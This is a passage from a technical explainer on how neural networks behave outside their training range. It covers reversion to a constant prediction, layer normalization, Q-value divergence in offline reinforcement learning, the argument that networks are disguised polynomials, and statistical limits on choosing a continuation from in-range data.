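A Snake network can therefore also drift away from a periodic signal. If training leaves a slope of 0.01 in the straight part, the prediction is off by 1 at x = 100.

### Many inputs and the return to a constant

In these examples, the new inputs are larger numbers than those in the training data. Image-recognition networks take thousands of pixel values as input. A blurred photograph has an unfamiliar pattern of pixel values, but the values are in the same range as those in a sharp one.

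Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that predictions for such inputs drift toward the optimal constant solution. This is the single prediction that gives the lowest training loss if the model has to give the same answer for every input. What it looks like depends on the loss:

- For squared error, it is the average of the training outputs.
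- For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the share of each class in the training data.
- For networks that predict a bell curve instead of a number, it is a bell curve with the mean and variance of all the training outputs.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, using convolutional networks for the images and a transformer for the text. The shifts included noise, blur, sketches of objects the network had seen only in photographs, and skin images from other countries. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not separate the two sets, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. Across datasets and all three losses, predictions were closer to the optimal constant when the score was higher.

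The score has limits, some of which Kang and colleagues point out. A test set of only one familiar type of training image would score high, even though the network predicts well on it. The score also stops at 1, so it cannot rank shifts that are already easy to detect. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only shifted examples that the network had misclassified, to make the shift stronger. Networks are often less confident about examples they get wrong, so this choice may itself have moved the predictions toward the constant.

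The bell-curve networks' predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, which is evidence against the idea that the outputs just shrink toward zero. Shrinking could explain the behavior of a classifier with equally common classes, because outputs of zero give every class the same probability, which matches the optimal constant.

Kang and colleagues trace the effect to how signals pass through the layers. Each layer's trained weights respond strongly to a few combinations of the previous layer's outputs, the ones that occur in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs contain less of these combinations, so their signal weakens from layer to layer, and the constants that the layers add end up accounting for most of the output. Kang and colleagues computed the output from these constants alone and found that it was close to the optimal constant.

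Suppose a network estimates people's ages from photographs, and its last layer adds 40 to a signal that ranges from −30 to 40 for ordinary photographs. If blurring cuts the signal to a tenth of its usual size, every estimate falls between 37 and 44.

The theory behind this mechanism covers only two-class ReLU networks trained with the exponential loss and infinitesimal steps, a much narrower case than the experiments. Kang and colleagues prove that in sufficiently deep and wide networks of this type, each layer responds mainly to one direction, and an input whose features have little component along that direction produces a small output. They do not prove that unfamiliar inputs have such features. Their result for the constant in the last layer also assumes that the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

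Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial images, which an attacker changes slightly to cause mistakes, moved a digit classifier's predictions away from the optimal constant and produced a larger signal than normal in its layers. A network that estimated ages from faces returned toward the constant when the images were blurred, but not when they contained impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels). It predicted higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suggest that it may have treated uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus still contain much of what the network responds to.

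### Making the constant a cautious answer

If predictions return to a constant, a designer can choose the loss so that the constant leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a correct classification earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only when the network is more than 80% likely to be right.

Kang and colleagues trained one network to predict the reward for each action. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, compared with 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back on these averages abstains. An ordinary classifier has no such fallback, because its optimal constant prediction is the share of each class. In tests on four datasets, the reward network abstained more often as the images became more unusual, while the classifier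 almost never did. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward network earned increasingly more than the classifier as the shift grew. Kang and colleagues do not claim that this is the best way to decide when to abstain.

### Bounded outputs are not always cautious

Classifiers usually end with a softmax function, which turns one score per class into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

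Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so a classifier's output cannot diverge, but the scores z_k have no such limit. In a ReLU network, the scores and the differences between them eventually change linearly along any straight path away from the origin. If one of two classes has a score lead equal to 0.5 times the distance from the origin, its probability is 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at a distance of 20.

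Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that ReLU classifiers almost always make high-confidence predictions far from their training data. For images, they propose a training method that enforces low confidence on such inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class, which in a ReLU network comes to dominate the original classes as the input moves away from the training data.

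This is compatible with the results of Kang and colleagues, whose classifiers became less confident on unfamiliar images, because the inputs change in different ways. Hein and colleagues consider inputs that move arbitrarily far from the training data, while a sketch or a blurred photograph stays within the usual range of pixel values.

### How layer normalization limits a prediction

Layer normalization is a step that many networks apply between layers. For each input, it takes the values z_j of all the units in a layer, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation s:

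(z_j − μ)/s

If an input gets ten times larger, the values, their mean and their standard deviation all grow about tenfold, and the factor cancels in normalization. The later layers receive almost the same numbers as before, so the prediction approaches a constant along any direction.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025), Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne prove a general version of this for infinitely wide networks. The proof again uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), so the prediction, averaged over random starting constants, is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. Without normalization, these similarities can grow without limit, and the paper shows that for some training sets the predictions do too. A single normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps the similarities below a fixed limit. The weights in the sum are fixed once training ends,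 so the prediction is bounded too.

The ceiling can be far above any training output, because it grows with the number of training points and the similarity between them. It also depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues prove that networks with layer normalization can fit the data perfectly and still produce outputs of any size if the weights don't have to come from gradient descent.

In tests, predictions from networks with normalization levelled off soon after the edge of the data, wherever the normalization layer was, while predictions from networks without it continued in a straight line. One test used 45,730 protein structures. The networks learned from proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and then made predictions for larger ones. R² on the larger proteins was 0.50 with one or more normalization layers and 0.31 without any. On small proteins, the scores were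 nearly equal. Normalization also helped a network that estimated ages from the faces of people whose ethnic category was missing from the training data.

Ziomek and colleagues caution that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. On a linear function, their normalized networks flattened out when they should have kept rising.

### When predictions feed back into training

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns only from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try new ones. Many methods train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. The training target for each recorded step is

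r + γ · (the largest value of Q over all actions in the next situation)

where r is the reward received and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum often falls on an action that is missing from the record, where the estimate is pure extrapolation. If the network's straight tail slopes upward there, the target is too high, and the error enters the training data.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call the resulting loop self-excitation. They computed the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a ReLU network with two inputs and found that adjusting the network to change its prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changes its prediction at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. If the distant point supplies the target, raising the estimate by 1 raises the target by almost 4.5. The gap between them widens, so the next update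 raises the estimate by even more.

Yue and colleagues derived a formula for this growth. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, one divided by the size of the estimate should fall in a straight line and reach zero at a predictable step. They fitted the line to steps 450 to 500 of a training run and predicted a crash at step 605, which is when the run crashed. A network whose predictions grow only linearly with distance can therefore still produce explosive errors if those predictions become targets for further training.

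Layer normalization weakens the link between a network's outputs at nearby and distant points. Yue and colleagues found that it kept value estimates stable, whereas weight decay and dropout, two common regularization methods, did little to stabilize them. Batch normalization, which normalizes across a batch of examples instead of across the units of a layer, made the estimates oscillate. When only 1% of the recorded steps were available, layer normalization raised one method's total score on nine simulated walking and running tasks from 50 to 300. On the full datasets it made little difference.

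*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, by Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), gives a simpler argument for the limit. If the last hidden layer is normalized, the estimate cannot exceed the length of the final weight vector times a constant, even for actions that are not in the data. They also fitted networks to the distance from the origin, using points inside a circle of radius 0.5. Outside the circle, the ordinary network's predictions grew without limit and the normalized network's did not. The true distance keeps growing, so the normalized network's predictions are not accurate far from the circle.

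Limiting a network's estimates may not be enough to improve its decisions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares recorded actions with the actions that a trained network rated highest. In one walking task, the recorded actions had an average size of 0.62, where 1 is the largest possible. The highest-rated actions averaged 0.95 without layer normalization and 0.94 with it. In three other tasks, the highest-rated actions averaged 0.98 or 0.99, with or without layer normalization. The estimates still rose toward the edge of the allowed actions, and even a small rise was enough to make an action near the edge the highest-rated. The paper's remedy is to multiply the rewards by a constant, which in combination with layer normalization makes the network treat distant actions as less similar to recorded ones. It also trains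 the network to give very low values to actions far outside the allowed range.

### When each behaviour applies

These results fit together once the type of network and the type of change in the input are clear.

| Behaviour outside the data | Network | Change in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line without limit | ReLU or GELU, plain numerical output, no normalization | Moves far in one direction |
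| Plateau | Sigmoid or tanh units, or layer normalization | Moves far in one direction |
| Near-certain choice of one class | ReLU classifier with softmax, no normalization | Moves far in one direction |
| Drift toward the optimal constant | Many inputs, with or without normalization | Unfamiliar pattern, ordinary size |

*Exactness at Inference* reconciles linear divergence with the results of Kang and colleagues by pointing to bounded outputs, normalization and the large number of inputs. But Kang and colleagues found the same weakening of signals in networks with batch normalization, layer normalization and no normalization, so normalization cannot be essential. Bounded outputs cannot be essential either, because the effect also appeared in networks trained on squared error.

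The number of input dimensions seems to matter more. Ziomek and colleagues note that their example of unlimited growth requires training inputs that point in similar directions from the origin. In very high dimensions, most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular, and the NTK of a ReLU network is almost constant until the inputs are quite large. A new input can therefore be very unlike the training data without being far enough out for the network's linear growth to dominate.

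The same network can give smaller outputs for unfamiliar patterns and larger outputs for larger inputs. The theory of Kang and colleagues mostly concerns ReLU networks without added constants, and only inputs of length 1 or less. In such a network, multiplying every input value by 100 multiplies the output by 100. An image with an unfamiliar pattern might give an output of 0.01 where a typical training image gives 1, but multiplying its pixel values by 100 would raise the output to 1.

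### Is a plausible constant more dangerous than a ramp?

*Exactness at Inference* argues that a return to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than divergence, because a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion. If a network that estimates ages returns 300 for a damaged photograph, the error is obvious, but an estimate of 38 may go unquestioned.

The argument is strongest for someone reading predictions from a network trained on squared error, which doesn't indicate its uncertainty. It is weaker for networks that also predict a variance, since Kang and colleagues found that the variance rises as the prediction approaches the constant. The reward network in their experiments abstained in these cases.

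Linear extrapolation is also hard to spot near the edge of the data. When a ReLU network trained on x² continues in a straight line past x = 3, someone who does not know the true function would not find its predictions absurd even at x = 6.

As long as the true values stay within the range of the training outputs, a constant inside that range also limits the error to the width of the range, while a ramp can be wrong by any amount. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images. If the images are brighter than any in the training data, a ramp could send an extreme voltage to the motors before anyone suspects a problem. The ramp is worse still in offline reinforcement learning, because the system searches for the actions with the highest estimates.

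An automatic check can detect predictions outside the range of the training outputs, but not predictions that return to the average of those outputs. Capping predictions at the edge of that range protects the robot arm, but it also turns the ramp into a constant that looks plausible. A system that caps its predictions should therefore record when it does so.

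## Whether neural networks are polynomials in disguise

None of the tails in the previous two sections grows like a high power of x, but Cheng and colleagues expect neural networks to go wrong at the edges of their data just as polynomials do. In the Mad (Data) Scientist blog post *Neural Networks Are Essentially Polynomial Regression*, Norman Matloff, one of Cheng's three coauthors, suggested that analysts could abandon neural networks and fit polynomials instead.

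### The argument

1. On a bounded interval, some polynomial comes as close as one likes to any continuous activation function. This is the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Cheng and colleagues consider the restriction to a bounded interval harmless because real data are bounded: no human is 200 years old.
2. Feeding one polynomial into another multiplies their degrees. If the activation is t², the first hidden layer produces quadratics, the second produces polynomials of degree 4 and the third produces polynomials of degree 8.
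3. A network is therefore, in essence, a polynomial regression whose degree rises with every layer.
4. Networks should therefore have the faults of high-degree polynomials. These include huge predictions near and beyond the edges of the data, and the problem may get worse from layer to layer.

Cheng and colleagues claim that fitting a neural network mimics polynomial regression, and that the two are identical when software computes an activation such as tanh from a Taylor series. They intend this as a stronger claim than the familiar fact that polynomials and networks can both approximate any continuous function.

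### What they tested

Their experiments tested for multicollinearity, not extrapolation. Multicollinearity means that one column of a regression's inputs is nearly a weighted sum of the others, as with the powers of x in a high-degree polynomial. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor, and values above 10 are a common warning sign. In a network with 64 units per hidden layer, trained on the MNIST digits, the average factor was 4.4 in the first layer, 54 in the second and about 3 × 10¹³ in the output layer.

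The last figure probably has nothing to do with polynomials. A digit classifier normally ends in a softmax, whose ten probabilities add up to 1, so each is exactly 1 minus the sum of the other nine. The rise from 4.4 to 54 is better evidence, but it is about the stability of the fit, not what happens outside the data.

Another of their experiments is evidence against the fourth step. They predicted athletes' final ranks in the Crossfit Open, an amateur competition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median error was 0.070 for a polynomial of degree 1, 0.071 for degree 2, 0.299 for degree 3 and 87 for degree 4. A ReLU network with two layers of five units had an error of 0.081. The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the network had penalties on large weights.

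Cheng and colleagues also reported that polynomials predicted at least as well as networks on every dataset they tried. The widest gap was on 1,030 samples of concrete, where the correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.869 for a quadratic and 0.608 and 0.546 for two networks. In *A Concrete Question* (2019), the blogger Enthusiasm Curbed trained a simple network on the same data in under two minutes and got a correlation of 0.925 (95% confidence interval 0.897 to 0.945). The test samples may have differed, since Cheng and colleagues' paper does not clearly describe how it split the data. Matloff replied, and an update to the post notes that the paper contained an error.

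A later result supports the blogger. In *TMPNN*, Ivanov and Ailuro (2024) report a mean squared error of 22.7 for an ordinary MLP on the concrete data. The strengths have a standard deviation of about 16.7 megapascals, so the correlation is roughly 0.96. They had no reason to overstate the MLP's accuracy, because they were proposing a polynomial model, which had an error of 26.5.

Polynomials can still perform well against neural networks inside the range of the data. After criticism of the first version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues added an image test, in which a quadratic in 100 summary variables classified 98.7% of MNIST digits correctly. But *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks* (2025) reports that degree-4 polynomials had about twice the bias of a network in recovering the parameters of an economic model.

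### A polynomial that matches ReLU on an interval

A worked example shows what the approximation step provides. ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2. Replacing |x| with x² + 1/8 gives the quadratic

(x + x² + 1/8)/2

ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and replacing |x| with x² + 1/8 turns it into a quadratic. The error in the replacement is x² − |x| + 1/8, which equals (|x| − ½)² − 1/8. For x between −1 and 1, this error lies between −1/8 and 1/8, so the quadratic stays within 1/16 of ReLU. No polynomial of degree 3 or lower has a smaller maximum error on this interval. The best polynomial of degree 4, (x + 0.0676 + 1.9303x² − 1.0655x⁴)/2, stays within about 1/30.

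| x | ReLU | Quadratic | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3.06 | −35.9 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.06 | −32.9 |

The degree-4 polynomial is nearly twice as accurate inside the interval but about ten times worse at 3. Raising the degree further improves the match only slowly, because polynomials are smooth and ReLU has a kink. The error falls roughly as 0.14/n for degree n, so matching ReLU to within 0.001 takes a degree of about 140.

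In a 2018 blog post, *role professional singer ham*, the statistician Dan Simpson was sceptical of the appeal to Stone–Weierstrass because the construction in the theorem converges very slowly. He was also alarmed by high-degree regression on plain powers of x with no penalty on the weights. He still thought the analogy between networks and polynomials could help improve networks. A commenter added that the approximation works only if the values arriving from the previous layer stay inside the interval.

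Bounded data do not guarantee that a hidden unit's input stays in the range where the Taylor polynomial is accurate. The unit receives w·x + b, and training can make w large even if x is never above 1. *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression* (2021) shows one network whose polynomial copy works and another whose copy fails because many hidden units receive values outside that range. *NN2Poly* (2021), a method for converting trained networks into polynomials, therefore constrains the weights during training and caps the degree. The Taylor series for tanh around zero converges only between −π/2 and π/2, so software needs another method to compute tanh outside that interval.

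Small errors can also push values out of the interval. Suppose ten layers each apply ReLU to a single number. An input of 1 stays 1 throughout. With the quadratic in place of ReLU, the number becomes 1.06 after one layer, 1.16 after two, 3.3 after six and about 105,000 after ten.

This problem arises in practice with some encryption schemes that let a server compute on data it cannot read. These schemes allow only addition and multiplication, so ReLU has to be replaced with a polynomial. *Sisyphus* (2021) describes replacements of degree 2 to 9, fitted to ReLU on intervals with half-widths from 0.5 to 50. They failed in most deeper networks because the values passed between layers grew exponentially with depth, a problem known as escaping activations. According to *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023), training a network after simply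 swapping ReLU for its polynomial approximation makes all the weights infinite within a few passes through the data. *PAPER* (2025) notes that such polynomials have worked in shallow networks. The failures in deeper networks suggest that ReLU networks are not polynomials in every way that matters.

### Does depth raise the degree?

With polynomial activations, the degree of the network's output can grow with depth. For ReLU, Cheng and colleagues write that successive layers compute a piecewise polynomial "of higher and higher degree", though they add that it may be only piecewise linear. It is always piecewise linear, because a linear function of a linear function is linear, so each piece has degree at most 1 at any depth.

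Even with a polynomial activation, fitting a network differs from polynomial regression. A polynomial of degree 8 in ten inputs has 43,758 freely adjustable coefficients. A network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of 64 units and the activation t² also has degree 8, but only about 9,100 weights and constants. So the network can produce only some of those polynomials, and gradient descent may not find the best one.

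### Inside the range and outside it

Inside the training range, some polynomial matches a network's predictions to any desired accuracy. But a least-squares fit to the same data may not find that polynomial, and the network may not oscillate as a high-degree fit does.

The argument doesn't show how the network behaves outside the range. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, polynomials can closely approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, including the sine and the absolute value, yet neither of these functions explodes outside it. The polynomial may explode there, but the network no longer has to stay close to it. One can choose a wider interval, such as −10 to 10 for data between −1 and 1, but a polynomial that stays close to a ReLU network there must also follow the network's straight tails.

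Experiments confirm that the two kinds of model extrapolate differently. Ivanov and Ailuro used 308 measurements of the water resistance of yacht hulls. In each of four tests, they held out the samples with the highest values of one variable and trained on the rest. The table gives R² on the held-out samples. A negative score means the model did worse than always predicting the average resistance of those samples.

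| Held-out samples | MLP | Polynomial regression |
|---|---|---|
| Fullest hulls (prismatic coefficient) | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Widest hulls relative to draught | 0.88 | −0.61 |
| Highest speeds | −0.53 | 0.89 |
| Highest resistance | −0.49 | 0.83 |

The polynomial did well when extrapolating in speed, where the MLP failed, but it did worst when extrapolating in hull shape, which the MLP handled well. Resistance rises steeply with speed, which suits a polynomial. Hull shape affects resistance less, so the extra polynomial terms mostly add error.

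Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, found a similar difference in physics. They trained low-degree polynomials and MLPs with GELU or tanh activations on one side of a phase transition, such as the temperature below which a material becomes magnetic, and predicted measurements on the other side. The error, as a share of the variance of the true values, was between 0.1% and 5% for the polynomials on four of the five transitions and between 11% and 32% for the MLPs.

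One of these four cases involved the energy of a magnet as a function of temperature and magnetization. The energy has one minimum above the critical temperature and two below it. When fitted to data from above the critical temperature, the polynomial model predicted the two minima, but the MLP did not. The true energy was itself a polynomial of degree 4 in the magnetization, so the polynomial model already had the right form.

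On the fifth transition, in which a heated fluid starts to circulate, the MLP's error was 1.8%, compared with 3.2% for the polynomial. The temperatures it had to predict there followed the same straight profile at every level of heating, so the levelling off of its tanh units happened to be nearly right. But the MLP located the start of circulation less accurately than the polynomial did.

### Networks that really are polynomials

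The claim is literally true of some networks. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose activation is a fixed power of its input, so that the output is a polynomial in the inputs. With the activation t² and L hidden layers, the degree is at most 2^L, which is 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten. (A footnote by Cheng and colleagues gives the degree as the activation's degree times the number of layers. That would be 6 for three layers, which contradicts their own example.)

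Xu and colleagues trained networks of this type on quadratic functions of one or eight inputs. The training inputs lay between −1 and 1 and the test inputs between −5 and 5. Networks with one hidden layer extrapolated well, but those with three did not. Xu and colleagues also count the output layer, so they call these two-layer and four-layer networks.

The formula for the network has no added constants, so every term of the deeper network has degree exactly 8. Multiplying the input by 5 therefore multiplies the output by 390,625, while a pure quadratic grows 25-fold. Such a network can only approximate a quadratic, and only within the range of the training data.

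With constants, the deeper network could represent the quadratic exactly, but training would have to cancel all the higher powers. By the Chebyshev growth law, an error of 0.001 inside the range can grow to at most 0.049 at x = 5 for a quadratic, but to as much as 46,000 for a polynomial of degree 8. Cheng and colleagues' prediction is right for these networks, including its claim about depth.

### How designers limit the growth

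One way to limit growth is to raise the degree more slowly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, study networks that multiply the outputs of several layers, unit by unit:

y₁ = σ(W₁x), y₂ = σ(W₂x) ∗ y₁, y₃ = σ(W₃x) ∗ y₂, …

where σ is ReLU, each W is a matrix of weights and ∗ multiplies matching entries. (The formula leaves out scaling factors, which keep the output at a normal size when training starts.) Each extra factor raises the degree by one instead of doubling it, so N factors give degree N. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the NTK regime, the prediction follows a function of degree at most N along any ray beyond the data. In the applications they cite, N is at most 15. That is still high for extrapolation, since a term of degree 15 grows about 33,000-fold when the distance doubles.

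In their experiments, a network with such products roughly continued x³ + x² − 10x + 5 past its data, while an ordinary network continued in a straight line. Wu and colleagues also state that a degree-2 network recovers a quadratic exactly if the training points include those one unit from the origin in both directions along each input axis. This condition is too weak as stated, because x₁x₂ is zero at all of these points, so no method could distinguish it from the constant zero using such data. Their own test used x₁² + x₂², which has no product of different inputs. The network extrapolated it when the data surrounded the origin but failed when both inputs were always positive.

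Ivanov and Ailuro allow a far higher degree but tie the coefficients together. Their model applies the same low-degree polynomial map repeatedly. If the map has degree k and the model applies it p times, the result has degree k^p. Training starts from the identity map, which leaves its input unchanged, and the weights on higher powers usually stay small.

The map x → x + 0.05x² shows why this restrains growth. Applying it three times gives a polynomial of degree 8, but the coefficient of x⁸ is 0.05⁷, less than a billionth. An input of 1 becomes 1.17 and an input of 5 becomes 11.6. An input of 50 becomes about 147,000, so the output still explodes, but at larger inputs.

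Ivanov and Ailuro tested the idea on noisy data from the line y = x. An ordinary polynomial of degree 41 wobbled inside the range of the data and extrapolated badly, and penalizing large weights did not improve its extrapolation. Their model had the same number of weights but degree 125, and its weights ranged from about −0.08 to 0.11. It was smoother and stayed near the line farther past the data, though not indefinitely. The initial weights matter a great deal. On a dataset about aircraft wing noise, a model that applied a cubic map five times had an R² of 0.92 when it started from the identity and −1.07 when all the weights started at zero.

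This design comes from physics. Each application of the map resembles a small time step in the numerical solution of a differential equation, so the model in effect learns how a system evolves. On the yacht data it scored 0.99, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.90 in the four tests, avoiding the failures of both the MLP and the ordinary polynomial. It also won a contest to predict the output of a gas-processing plant under unfamiliar conditions, where a degree-32 version with 25 input variables had an average error of about 1%, compared with 10% for a standard method based on decision trees. Its results on other common datasets were only average, and Ivanov and Ailuro recommend it mainly when there is evidence that a dynamical system produced the data.

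## Why data inside a range cannot fix the continuation

Polynomials and ReLU networks extrapolate well when the true function continues the way the model does. The training data cannot determine which continuation is right, because many functions that agree inside the range differ outside it.

Functions that agree on the data but differ outside its range are easy to construct. Suppose the inputs run from −1 to 1 and a ReLU network fits the readings well. Adding one more hidden unit, a·max(0, x − 1), changes nothing inside the range for any value of a, but adds a to the slope past x = 1. For a polynomial fitted to n data points, the equivalent term is a(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x_n), which is zero at every data point and grows without limit outside the range. Demanet and Townsend's lower bound uses the same idea, with two functions that cannot be told apart using noisy readings.

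### How often a test can pick the right function

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Leonel Aguilar and three colleagues put a number on the difficulty. Suppose an analyst knows that the true function is either P₁ or P₂ and has n readings from inside the range, each with independent bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two functions over the training inputs, and define

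t = √n · ε/σ

Their Proposition 1 covers every possible procedure for choosing between P₁ and P₂. For at least one of the two functions, the procedure is right with probability at most

Φ(t/2)

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below z. If t = 0.1, the limit is Φ(0.05), or about 52%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. It rises to 69% at t = 1, 84% at t = 2 and 98% at t = 4.

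The proof treats the n readings as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Each function predicts a point in that space, and the two predicted points are typically √n·ε apart. The best procedure picks the function whose point is closer to the readings. Only the noise along the line joining the two points affects this choice, and it has standard deviation σ. The procedure picks the wrong function when this noise moves the readings more than halfway to the wrong point, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(t/2).

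Between −π and π, the sine and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by a root-mean-square 0.0016. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, no method can tell which of the two functions produced a set of 39 readings more than about 52% of the time. With 1,000 readings the limit is 60%, and reaching 98% takes about 62,500. At x = 3π, however, the two functions are almost 800 apart.

The limit is informative only when t is small. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that it is uninformative for their own small experiments, which have little or no noise. But collecting more data does not solve the problem in general, because ε can be exactly zero. The ReLU network with the extra unit equals the original network everywhere inside the range, so t is zero however many readings are taken.

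Extrapolation poses a different problem from the one in the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Under that theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over every conceivable function. Assuming that the true function is smooth removes that obstacle, because nearby inputs then have similar outputs. Smoothness does not help to choose between the sine and its Taylor polynomial, since both are smooth. An assumption about the function's behaviour everywhere can help. For example, knowing that its values never exceed 1 rules out the polynomial.

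### Cross-validation and a strip beyond the edge

Analysts often choose between models by cross-validation. They split the training data into parts, fit each model to all parts but one, measure its error on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been held out once. All the parts come from the same range, so Proposition 1 applies to cross-validation too.

Aguilar and colleagues tested cross-validation on 200 slightly noisy readings of sin x between −π and 0. The candidates were a weighted sum of sin x and cos x, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line. Cross-validation picked the sine-cosine sum in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. The sum probably won so often because it has the fewest weights, and so picks up the least noise, of the candidates that can follow the curve. The researchers also scored the candidates on 100 readings between 0 and π, just outside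 the fitted data, and this picked the sine-cosine sum in all 300 trials.

Their Proposition 2 explains the improvement. Suppose a strip beyond the edge contains m readings, and D is the root-mean-square difference between two known functions at those inputs. The best procedure picks the right function with probability exactly Φ(t/2), where t is now √m·D/σ. The strip helps because D can be much larger than ε there. For the sine and its Taylor polynomial, D is about 0.019, or twelve times ε, in the strip from π to π + 0.5, so fewer than 450 readings there separate the two functions as reliably as 62,500 inside the range.

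By Corollary 3, if the gap between the functions is at least r times the distance past the edge, and the readings are spread evenly over a strip of width δ, then D is at least rδ/√3. A strip of width √3·ε/r is therefore wide enough to make D at least ε.

This is only a break-even width. If ε = 0.01, r = 0.5 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, it is about 0.035, and 100 readings in a strip that wide guarantee only t = 1, the same as 100 readings inside the range. In a strip ten times as wide, 100 readings give t = 10, and the right choice is practically certain.

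When the researchers varied the strip width in the sine test, they estimated the break-even width at about 0.017. With strips 0.02 wide, the researchers picked the best candidate in only 57% to 69% of trials, which is worse than cross-validation. The rate rose to 77% to 90% at a width of 0.16 (about 5% of the training range) and about 99% at 0.64. A strip of any width cannot distinguish between functions that agree up to its outer end, even if they diverge beyond it.

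### The sine and its Taylor polynomial

Aguilar and colleagues also compared four kinds of model on 128 exact readings of the sine between −π and π, and tested them between π and 3π:

- an MLP with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units
- TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on artificial tables, which fills in a new table without further training
- TimesFM, a network trained in advance on many time series, which treats the readings as a series to continue
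- SINDy, a regression method that starts with a library of candidate terms and drops those with small weights

The SINDy library contained every power up to the ninth, so SINDy fits an ordinary polynomial when x is its only input. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of the average absolute true value, so a model that always predicted zero would score 100%.

| Model | Input: x | Inputs: sin x and cos x |
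|---|---|---|
| MLP | 156% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 9% | 1% |
| SINDy | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

With x as the input, the MLP and TabPFN did worse than always predicting zero, and SINDy's polynomial diverged. But when the researchers gave SINDy readings from the Taylor polynomial instead of the sine, it continued the polynomial with no measurable error, so it was not a bad method in itself.

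TimesFM did best on x alone, but it also continued the Taylor polynomial's readings as a wave. Those predictions were within 9.5% of the sine and 99.8% off the polynomial itself. The repeating series in its earlier training probably biased TimesFM toward predicting waves, so its success on the sine reflects that bias more than the 128 readings.

The features sin x and cos x help because they place every input on a circle. Inputs 2π apart land on the same point, so each test input falls where the training data are, and the model interpolates around the circle instead of extrapolating along x.

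These features also supply much of the answer, because one is the target itself and both have the right period. If the true function had been the Taylor polynomial, the same predictions would have been wrong by 99.8%. The experiment measures how much knowing the period helps, but an analyst would have to learn the period from somewhere else.

An approximately correct period still helps. In a test with two inputs, each repeating every 2π, the researchers shifted the test data by one full period. The root-mean-square error was 0.008 with the exact frequency, 0.05 with a frequency 2% too low, 0.26 with one 10% too low, and 0.55 with no periodic features. Inside the range, the features that were 10% off fitted slightly better than the exact ones, so the fit there did not reveal the wrong frequency.

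Using the right features for only some inputs can also be worse than using none. In another test, the output depended on the product of four periodic inputs. Networks given the right features for one, two or three of the inputs had errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a network given all four inputs unchanged.

### When the right features are not enough

The functions x² and 4^(x−1) both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they differ by at most about 0.26 between those points. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues took 150 noisy readings between 1 and 2 and tested predictions up to 10.

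For x², log y is linear in log x, and for the exponential, log y is linear in x. A least-squares line through log x and log y extrapolated the x² data with an error of 3.2%. A line through x and log y fitted the same data nearly as well, but it continued them as an exponential, with an error of more than 9,999%. On data from the exponential, the line in x extrapolated with an error of 13% and the line in log x with an error of 99.8%.

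The neural networks did poorly even with the right logarithms. On the x² data, the error was 83% for the MLP, 85% for TabPFN and 28% for TimesFM. The circle places the test inputs among the training inputs, but logarithms only bring them closer. Log x ran from 0 to 0.69 in training and up to 2.30 in testing, so the models still had to extrapolate. The MLP used tanh units, which level off. A ReLU network, which extrapolates in a straight line, might have done better on this target.

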